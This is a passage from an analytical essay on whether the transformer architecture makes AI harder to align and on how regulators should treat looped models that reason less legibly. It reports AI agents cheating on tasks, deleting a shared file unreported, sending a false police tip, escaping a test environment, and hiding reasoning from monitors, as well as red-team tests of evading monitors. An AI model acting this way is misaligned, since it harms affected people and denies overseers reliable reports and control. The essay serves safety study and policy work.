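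The approach doesn't require any particular architecture. A transformer could write both the dosing program and the proof, and nobody would need to trust the transformer, because the verifier checks the result. Switching to another architecture wouldn't make the world model easier to write.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, would remove the goals instead. Their Scientist AI explains observations and answers questions but doesn't try to achieve anything in the world. It has a world model that generates theories to explain the data and an inference machine that uses those theories to answer questions, and both keep track of uncertainty. The probability of an answer is an average over the theories:

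P(answer) = Σ P(theory) × P(answer if the theory is true)

Bengio and colleagues suggest using such a system as a guardrail for AI agents. Suppose an agent is about to delete some old files. One theory, which has a 90% probability, is that nobody needs the files, and deleting them would then have a 1% chance of causing harm. The other theory, which has a 10% probability, is that another team still uses them, and the chance of harm would then be 50%. The overall chance of harm is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 50% = 5.9%. A guardrail that blocks anything above 2% would stop the deletion, but a system that used only the most likely theory would allow it.

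One difficulty is that people can turn an answer machine into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would best achieve some goal and carrying out its answers. Many customers would want to, because an agent can do their work for them. Another difficulty is that computing the average exactly is impossible for realistic problems, so a neural network has to approximate it, and the approximation could be worst in unusual situations. As with guaranteed safe AI, that network could be a transformer, because Bengio and colleagues want to change what the network learns to do rather than its architecture.

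Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, wants a larger change. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he describes a system that uses a world model to predict the results of possible actions, scores those results with a cost module, and chooses the actions with the lowest cost. The designers fix part of the cost, and learning can't change it. LeCun calls such systems objective-driven. A household robot might have a cost for not bringing the coffee and a much larger one for moving quickly near a person. If its world model is accurate, the robot will look for a route that avoids the person, and a prompt can't make it ignore the larger cost.

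However, the rule is only as good as the cost it uses. The Lego agent also had an explicit objective, and flipping the brick satisfied it. LeCun's cost module also resembles the kind of reward that worries Byrnes, who argued in 2023 that LeCun's plan left the alignment problem unsolved. LeCun and Byrnes agree that future AI will probably need something other than today's language models, but they disagree about whether it will be safer.

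Even LeCun's programme uses transformers. They are the main parts of V-JEPA 2, a world model that Meta released in 2025 to test some of his ideas. The model learned from video and could plan simple movements for a robot arm. It differs from a chatbot in what it predicts and how it chooses actions.

None of these three proposals has produced a general-purpose system as capable as the leading language models, so nobody knows how much capability developers would lose by adopting one of the proposals, or whether its safety advantages would remain in an equally capable system.

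### Making the transformer easier to read

OpenAI researchers have tried to simplify the transformer's internal workings while keeping the architecture. In an ordinary transformer, each neuron in a feed-forward network connects to every number in the residual stream, so a researcher who wants to know what the neuron does has thousands of connections to trace. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) forced nearly all the weights to be zero during training. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

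One of their test tasks was to close a piece of quoted text in a computer program with the right kind of mark, single or double. The researchers removed every part of the model that this task didn't need and examined what was left:

1. An early feed-forward step computes two things at the opening mark. One neuron responds to any quotation mark, and another distinguishes double from single.
2. At the end of the text, an attention head uses the first signal as its key to find the opening mark.
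3. The head uses the second signal as its value, which copies the type of mark to the current position.
4. The model predicts a closing mark of that type.

This completely explains a small piece of behaviour, and the researchers could test the explanation by deleting those few connections. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary transformers that predicted equally well.

But Gao and colleagues estimate that a weight-sparse model takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as an ordinary model with similar abilities. If the ordinary model cost $1 million to train, the sparse one would cost $100 million to $1 billion. The researchers also had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. GPT-3, by comparison, has 175 billion weights. They suggest that small sparse models could help to explain parts of ordinary ones, which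 would be much cheaper than replacing them.

Strictly speaking, this isn't a new architecture either, because it uses the layers of a transformer and only adds a limit on the weights during training.

Changes to the architecture may also help, with much smaller drawbacks. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* re-examines InceptionV1, an older image model that had convinced many researchers that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. Its most famous example was a neuron that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers who first studied the model's last layer could interpret almost none of its neurons. Cammarata reports that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret in a version that has the same size and training data but includes architectural improvements engineers had made for other reasons.

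If this is right, it is the clearest evidence here that architecture affects how well people can understand a model, because size and data stayed the same. It would also weaken the case for spending 100 times more on a sparse model. But Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, presents the general claim as a working hypothesis, and this result concerns an image model.

Some evidence from language models supports this. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) summarises another Goodfire post, in which removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in a mixture-of-experts model raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. Nobody outside the leading companies knows whether this also holds for their private architectures.

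A readable model can still behave badly. It would be easier to check, but its developer would still have to recognise the dangerous parts and find a way to change them.

### How much does behaviour vary between models?

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the security company Gray Swan, measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It covers 20 models and averages the share of runs in which an agent cheated over 25 scenarios. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and didn't report the deletion. The table gives some of the results, from Gray Swan and Faisal.

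| Model | Developer | Cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The figures are too uncertain for the order of models with similar scores to mean much. The plausible range for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, is 1.2% to 7.8%. But the gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is far too large to be due to chance. A low score could also mean that a model is good at recognising tests.

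We can't tell from the table which architecture is safest, because the companies at both ends of it have published few details of their designs. Cheating rates can also differ a lot between models from the same company. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated almost eight times as often as Gemini 4 Neon, and Claude Opus 5 cheated more than three times as often as Claude Opus 5.5. Outsiders can't tell how much the architectures changed along with the training.

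GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least in this test, but its architecture may be one of the hardest to check if it has the looped design reported for GPT-6 Astra.

Other evidence points to training as a major cause of the differences. AISI tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic on cybersecurity tasks and found attempts to cheat in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs, according to the Chinese news article *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026). AISI thinks cheating depends largely on a developer's training techniques, including alignment training, and not only on the model's capabilities. It treats its rates as lower bounds because the language model that looks for cheating may miss some cases.

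A model's behaviour can change a lot with its prompt, even when its architecture and weights stay the same. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models the same 23 cybersecurity tasks with three different prompts. The strictest prompt listed forbidden actions and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. It reduced cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, though four models cheated more with an anti-cheating prompt than without one. Any comparison between two architectures therefore has to give both the same instructions, and preferably test several sets of them.

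Further training can also reduce known problems with little compute. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents looked for training methods that would reduce ten problems, including deception and excessive agreement with users. Each trial trained a model for about 30 minutes on one chip. The best methods significantly reduced all ten problems while largely preserving the models' abilities, and they still worked on a separate benchmark and on models up to 4.7 times larger. The architecture stayed the same, so it had not been preventing these improvements.

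Researchers already knew how to measure these problems. Lindsey is less optimistic about alignment training in general, writing that it "often generalizes poorly". Anthropic's efforts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. For example, a model might learn to admit mistakes in conversation but still hide them when it works alone as an agent. Such a model could pass a test that resembles its training but still hide mistakes when deployed as an agent.

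Models that aren't transformers can have this problem too. Lindsey's remark is about Claude and doesn't compare it with another architecture, but goals also generalised badly in some of the experiments with convolutional networks that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini cite. One agent learned to reach a piece of cheese that was usually in the upper right corner of a maze. When researchers moved the cheese, the agent often went to the corner anyway, even if its training had included some mazes with the cheese elsewhere. The maze experiments don't show whether convolutional networks have the problem to the same degree as transformers.

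### What would a fair comparison require?

There is no good evidence that the transformer is harder or easier to align than another architecture of equal capability. The ordinary transformer has to write down long reasoning, which makes it easier to monitor but not necessarily better behaved. Most proposals for safer AI would change training, goals or the system around the model, and could still use transformers. Of the alternatives considered here, only some that aim to make models easier to interpret depend on changing the network's design.

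Researchers could measure the difference more directly. They could define difficulty as the amount of safety training a model needs before it misbehaves in less than, say, 1% of new situations. If one architecture needed 10,000 training examples and another needed 40,000, the second would be four times as hard to align by this measure. A fair test would have several steps:

1. Train both architectures on the same data until they are equally capable, and record how much computation each one took. Capability has to match because a weak model can look safe when it is only incompetent.
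2. Give both the same safety training in several different amounts, and repeat the experiment with different random starting weights.
3. Test them in situations that the training didn't cover. People who design attacks should have equal time to study each architecture, since the worst attack on Dream was one made for diffusion models.
4. Plant hidden faults in both, and count how many an independent team finds in a fixed time.

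The third step alone would take a lot of work. To reliably distinguish a 1% misbehaviour rate from a 2% rate, researchers would need about 2,300 test runs for each architecture, and more to account for differences between random starts.

Waleffe and colleagues trained transformer, Mamba and hybrid models on identical data, and these models provide part of the material needed to test which architecture is harder to align. A university with some outside funding could afford to compare them. The results might not predict the behaviour of much larger models, though, since the weakness in MiniMax's hybrid became clear only at a larger scale.

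## How can standards be written for a design that may change?

The European Union and California have made rules for the most advanced AI models without waiting for a fair comparison of architectures, and standards bodies are writing more. Hardly any of these rules mention the transformer, but some work well only while models keep certain features of today's transformers.

A hypothetical case makes the rules easier to compare. A developer sells a transformer with 64 layers and 50 billion parameters, trained on 20 trillion tokens. Its next model has the same layers but runs the middle 32 three times, so each token goes through 128 layer passes. This doubles the model's opaque serial depth under Redwood Research's formula, from 5,696 (as in the earlier 64-layer example) to 11,392.

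### What the current rules assume

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" to take extra steps, such as testing these models and reporting serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, for example because of its benchmark results or number of users. The Commission has been able to enforce these requirements since August 2, 2026. Its AI Office can demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures (Martino Lena, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, 2026).

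The threshold applies to any architecture, but developers can easily get the count wrong for a looped model. A common shortcut is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

This shortcut works for an ordinary transformer because each weight is used once per token, which takes about six operations in training. For the developer's first model, it gives 6 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the threshold. It gives the same total for the looped model if that model trains on the same number of tokens. But half of the looped model's weights are used three times per token, so the true total is about 1.2 × 10²⁵, which is above the threshold.

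A more efficient architecture can also bring a model below the threshold without making it less capable. In the SMELT experiments, looped models needed up to 18% less training computation for the same result. If a conventional model needs 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations, an equally capable looped one might need only 0.9 × 10²⁵. The threshold also excludes the computation a model uses to answer questions, which extra loops would increase.

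Developers can show that they comply with the Act by following the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, but Meta refused. Its safety chapter covers only models with systemic risk. The table shows how some of its measures would apply to the looped model.

| Subject | What the code requires | Effect of adding loops |
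|---|---|---|
| Tests during development | Developers choose what triggers a test | The suggested triggers include time and computation, but not a change of architecture |
| Levels of risk | Developers define levels by capability, and may add other measures | A model that is equally capable but harder to monitor can stay at the same level |
| Outside evaluators | They can read the chain of thought "if available" | They may find less in it |
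| Report to the AI Office | A high-level description of the architecture and how it differs from the developer's other models | The developer should mention the loops |
| Reasons for release | Why the risks are acceptable, and what would make that reasoning fail | The old reasoning may no longer hold |

Constantin is only partly right that the code turns the 2025 position paper's request to evaluate and report monitorability into a filing to the AI Office. Developers must report every test result that helps to explain a systemic risk, which could include monitorability results, but the code doesn't set a minimum level of monitorability.

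Developers also fill in a separate documentation form, which includes a general description of the architecture, according to the law firm DAC Beachcroft's *The EU AI Act and general purpose AI models*. The form recommends about 20 words for this description and gives a transformer as its example. "A transformer with 64 layers" would accurately describe both of the developer's models.

Architecture matters more when a developer wants to skip some of the checks. The encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that a company can avoid independent outside evaluation if it shows that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies. The comparison covers benchmark results and other characteristics, including architecture. Suppose the developer had used loops only to save money, so that the new model scored the same as a conventional one. The two would seem equally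 safe on benchmarks alone, but the difference in architecture would give the AI Office a reason to disagree. The exemption also makes it slightly cheaper for a company to keep a design it has already had approved.

### California and the standards bodies

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, has a higher threshold of 10²⁶ operations, including those used for later training. The invented developer's looped model would fall well below it. Before releasing a new model, developers above the threshold must publish a report that covers details such as the model's intended uses and whether it produces text or images, but the report doesn't have to describe the model's architecture. Large developers must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

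SB 53 requires developers to report certain safety incidents to the state, including some in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. The requirement describes behaviour, so it applies to any architecture. But a developer can report only the deception it notices, and it may notice less if the model writes down less of its reasoning.

Most formal AI standards have even less to do with architecture. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is a management standard that covers how an organisation assigns responsibility and handles risk. A company could switch to a looped model without changing any of the procedures the standard requires. The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers the robustness of neural networks, so it is limited to one broad type of model but not to transformers.

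CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, are writing standards for AI systems in high-risk uses such as recruitment. These standards are separate from the rules for general-purpose models. The work ran so late that in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published draft guidance in January 2026 on automated benchmark tests of language models. Testers could run the same tests on a looped model, but they would need to record how many loops it used.

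### Writing rules too early or too late

David Collingridge described the timing problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

The monitoring of AI reasoning shows how little time can separate these two stages. When the Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, nobody could have written a sensible rule about reading a chatbot's chain of thought. In July 2025, Korbak and colleagues warned about architectures that reason internally. Fourteen months later OpenAI released Astra, and Z.ai's looped GLM-5.4 followed in November 2026. If customers come to rely on cheaper looped models, a rule against them will cost much more than it would have in 2025.

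Mueller and Yoo point out that precise specifications give developers clearer guidance but go out of date sooner. They favour voluntary standards, partly because standards bodies can respond to new technology faster than legislatures can, and because rival standards can compete. But a developer who saves money by adding loops can ignore a voluntary standard that discourages doing so.

Collingridge accepted that early decisions will often be wrong and recommended choosing ones that are easy to correct. The AI Act fits this advice in one respect, since the Commission can change the computation threshold without a new law. California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to SB 53's definitions every year from 2027. In nuclear power, by contrast, Part 53 took effect seven years after Congress's instruction.

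Both provisions mainly help keep thresholds and definitions up to date. Lawmakers still have to decide what a developer must do when its architecture changes. They could ban the new design, set a performance test, require disclosure and new tests, or require a safety case.

### Banning the design

Regulators could ban models that run the same layer more than once per token. Inspectors could check a model's code for this, and developers would know before training whether their plan was illegal.

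But the developer could get around the ban by using 128 different layers, so a limit on depth would be fairer. A limit of 17,000, about the highest depth of any open model that reasons in text, would allow the developer's new model but prohibit a model that ran all 64 layers four times. However, nobody has shown that models become dangerous at 17,000 or any other depth.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, takes a milder approach. Its *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) advises developers to prefer architectures that need a chain of thought for long reasoning, "all else equal", until interpretability offers similar insight. It is sensible to specify when the preference should end. But all else is rarely equal, because developers who adopt loops expect better results or lower costs.

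### Testing performance

A performance standard would leave the architecture to the developer and limit how often dangerous behaviour gets past the safeguards. Redwood Research has sketched a suitable test in *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026). Testers give a model an ordinary task along with a harmful side task. One team tries to get the model to complete the side task unnoticed, while monitors try to catch the model. The team can start with a simple instruction, then search for better instructions, and finally train the model to hide what it is doing.

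The result depends on how hard the team tries. Suppose the standard allows up to 2% of harmful side tasks to succeed undetected. With a simple instruction, the rate might be 1% for both of the developer's models. After training, it might be 2% for the ordinary model and 9% for the looped one. The looped model would pass if the standard specified only the simple instruction, but fail if it required training.

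The main objection is that nobody yet knows how to write such tests well. *Flying blind into the AI age* (Osborne and Barez, 2026) says that better tools for measuring AI safety are urgently needed. *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko) reports that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. *The monitorability of frontier AI systems* (AI Security Institute, 2026) says that many monitoring techniques are also new and that their limits are poorly understood.

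The objection is stronger for some tests than for others. Testers can already measure how often a looped model refuses harmful requests at each number of loops, and a standard could require this now. They are much less able to show that a model would never sabotage its owner's work. A regulator could begin by setting limits on the behaviors that testers can measure and requiring developers only to report on the others.

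Developers also can't run performance tests until they have paid to train the model, and by then they have a strong reason to want it to pass.

### Disclosing the change and testing again

Redwood Research's proposal would give outsiders earlier warning. It covers every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public models of six months before, including prototypes that a company uses only internally. Companies would:

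- report the opaque serial depth of these models, with an outside organisation checking the figures;
- publish their evidence on how easy the models are to monitor, and let outside experts see the full results and run their own experiments;
- publish a policy on which architectures they consider worrying, and what evidence would show that such an architecture is acceptable.

The outside reviews would happen regularly, for example every six months, and perhaps also whenever a new architecture made a model significantly deeper. The hypothetical developer would report that its model's depth had doubled, and the experts would repeat the monitoring tests on both the old model and the looped one. If the looped model was just as easy to monitor, the developer would lose only some time and money.

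Redwood wrote the proposal for companies to adopt themselves, so a bad result wouldn't stop a release. A regulator could change that by requiring a satisfactory re-test before release. It would also have to say how large an increase in depth triggers a re-test. Suppose the threshold is a doubling. If the rule compares each model with its immediate predecessor, a company could raise depth by 90% twice and reach 3.6 times the original depth without a re-test. Comparing each model with the last one that had a full test would prevent this.

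Companies already disclose some of this voluntarily. OpenAI's system card for Astra has about 28 pages on monitorability, including an evaluation by UK AISI. But the company hasn't confirmed whether the model has loops, so outsiders know more about the decline in monitorability than about its possible causes.

For the invented developer, disclosure and re-testing seem better than a ban. Nobody needs to know in advance how much depth is too much, and regulators can easily drop the requirement if looped models turn out to be simple to monitor. The requirement also follows Collingridge's advice by producing the evidence regulators would need for a stricter rule.

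### Making a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain has required safety cases for offshore oil platforms since the early 1990s, after the Piper Alpha disaster of 1988 killed 167 people. The operator has to explain why its own platform is safe, and the regulator judges the explanation.

An AI developer might claim that no more than 1 in 1,000 attempts at sabotage will get past its safeguards. Suppose a monitor that reads the chain of thought misses 2% of attempts, and a second monitor, which sees only actions, misses 5% of those. The share missed by both is

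0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001

which just meets the claim. If looping causes the first monitor to miss 10% instead, and the second still misses 5% of what is left, the share rises to 0.005. The developer would have to improve its safeguards or give up the claim, although no rule mentions loops.

OpenAI already relies on this kind of argument. Pachocki and colleagues call monitorability "a core pillar of our safety cases". The EU code requires developers to justify a release and list the conditions that would undermine the justification, which comes close to requiring a safety case. A developer that relies on reading the chain of thought should list a move to a deeper architecture among those conditions.

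One weakness is that the developer writes both the argument and many of the standards for judging it. Martino Lena complains that companies still partly define what counts as safe and how much testing is enough. She proposes a public classification of these choices so that regulators can compare them without dictating them.

A safety case can also become a paperwork exercise. In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing 14 people. An official review found that the people who prepared its safety case missed the danger because they assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. Independent reviewers with the time and access to challenge a developer's evidence would reduce this risk. For AI, they would need to run their own tests on the looped model rather than only read the developer's results.

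### Finding out who was responsible

The design of a model also affects what investigators can learn after an accident. In *Suspicious Minds*, O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue that AI systems nobody can monitor undermine accountability, and that companies shouldn't make their systems more capable by making them harder to scrutinize. They describe several incidents from 2026 besides the attack on Hugging Face. In one, Anthropic's agents sent a false tip to a real police department. In another, Google's Gemini broke out of an outside company's test environment and hacked several companies.

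Someone investigating the false tip would want to know whether the agent believed the tip, knew it was false, or thought the police department was part of a simulation, because each explanation would call for a different fix. If the agent wrote out its plan, its chain of thought might show which explanation is right, but a deeper model might leave no record except the tip itself.

Courts often face a similar question about people. Criminal liability generally requires both a wrongful act and a guilty state of mind, according to an explainer from the legal site Just Security, but courts cannot observe a state of mind directly. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) point out that the law routinely infers intent from other evidence or attributes it to someone for practical reasons, and they argue that the law can treat AI systems similarly. If so, a court could hold a company responsible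 without seeing any of its model's reasoning.

This is a good answer to the worry that nobody would be liable, but it doesn't help engineers find the cause. A company that can't tell why its agent sent the tip can't be confident it has fixed the problem. Courts also need evidence to infer intent, and a chain of thought can be some of the best available.

According to *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026), US state laws require developers to report safety incidents but don't specify what evidence they must keep. A standard could require them to keep the chain of thought, a record of the agent's actions, the exact weights and the number of loops. Investigators could then rerun the model under the same conditions and examine its internal activity, which would matter most for models that write out little of their reasoning.

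### Can companies disclose an architecture without giving it away?

Companies don't want competitors to copy a new architecture that gives them an advantage. A draft of the EU code included a requirement to describe how a model's architecture departs from standard practice. An industry submission, *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, objected that this could reveal trade secrets.

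Redwood's proposal is meant to avoid this by having companies report a single number. Companies could give a model's depth as a multiple of some open model's depth, and outside checkers wouldn't necessarily have to see the design. They could interview employees instead, and employees could tell them if a figure was false. The figure would show if a model had become twice as deep, but not whether the developer had used loops or more layers. Government inspectors could see more of the design without publishing it. Martino Lena mentions a Hungarian proposal to place EU safety teams inside the leading AI companies.

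The *AI 2040 transparency plan* goes much further and proposes that the public should be able to see almost all algorithmic secrets, experiments and training runs immediately. This would make it much easier to check what companies are building, but it would also show every competitor how to build the same thing, so companies would have less reason to pay for the research.

Publishing models' internal chains of thought could make monitoring worse, because developers might feel pressure to tidy them up for readers. The Frontier Model Forum doesn't recommend public disclosure for this reason. The EU code avoids most of this pressure by giving access to selected evaluators.

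### Can companies game the measurements?

Once a rule depends on a number, companies have a reason to improve the number without making their models safer. They can do this with opaque serial depth in several ways. A developer can train a model to fit several reasoning steps into one pass, which leaves its depth unchanged. It can also train a shallow model to imitate a deep one, and the shallow model might inherit some of the deep one's dangers. Redwood Research suggests that companies disclose when they do this. Agents could also share parts of their internal memory directly, which might add little depth but would let them communicate in a form that people can't read.

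Redwood's definition of readable text closes one loophole in advance. A developer might translate a model's internal state into a long block of text and back between steps, then claim that the model reasons in readable language. The definition excludes such text because training would reward the model for storing its internal state there, not for writing text that means what it appears to mean.

Gaming matters less if depth only determines when a model needs more testing. A company that keeps a model's depth artificially low would avoid one trigger, but regular reviews could still expose the problem. Redwood also suggests comparing a new method's effect on a model's ability without a chain of thought to its effect on overall ability. Suppose a 10-point rise in overall ability had usually come with a 5-point rise in ability without a chain of thought. If a new architecture brought rises of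 10 and 9 points, outsiders would have a reason to look more closely, even if the reported depth hadn't changed.

### Do the rules protect established companies?

Large companies can spread the cost of compliance over more customers and can afford to send more people to standards meetings. Mueller and Yoo accept that industry can capture standards bodies but think good procedures and government support can keep the problem manageable. The EU code lets smaller companies submit less detailed reports and ask the AI Office for help.

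A duty to re-test deeper models might not favour established companies in the usual way. Large developers such as Z.ai are among those adopting loops, so they would pay for some of the first re-tests, while a start-up selling an ordinary transformer would pay nothing extra. What triggers a re-test matters more for a start-up whose new architecture is easier to inspect. If every change of architecture required a full re-test, that start-up would have to pay for one. If only a large increase in depth required it, the start-up could avoid the cost as long as its model was no deeper than those it hoped to replace.
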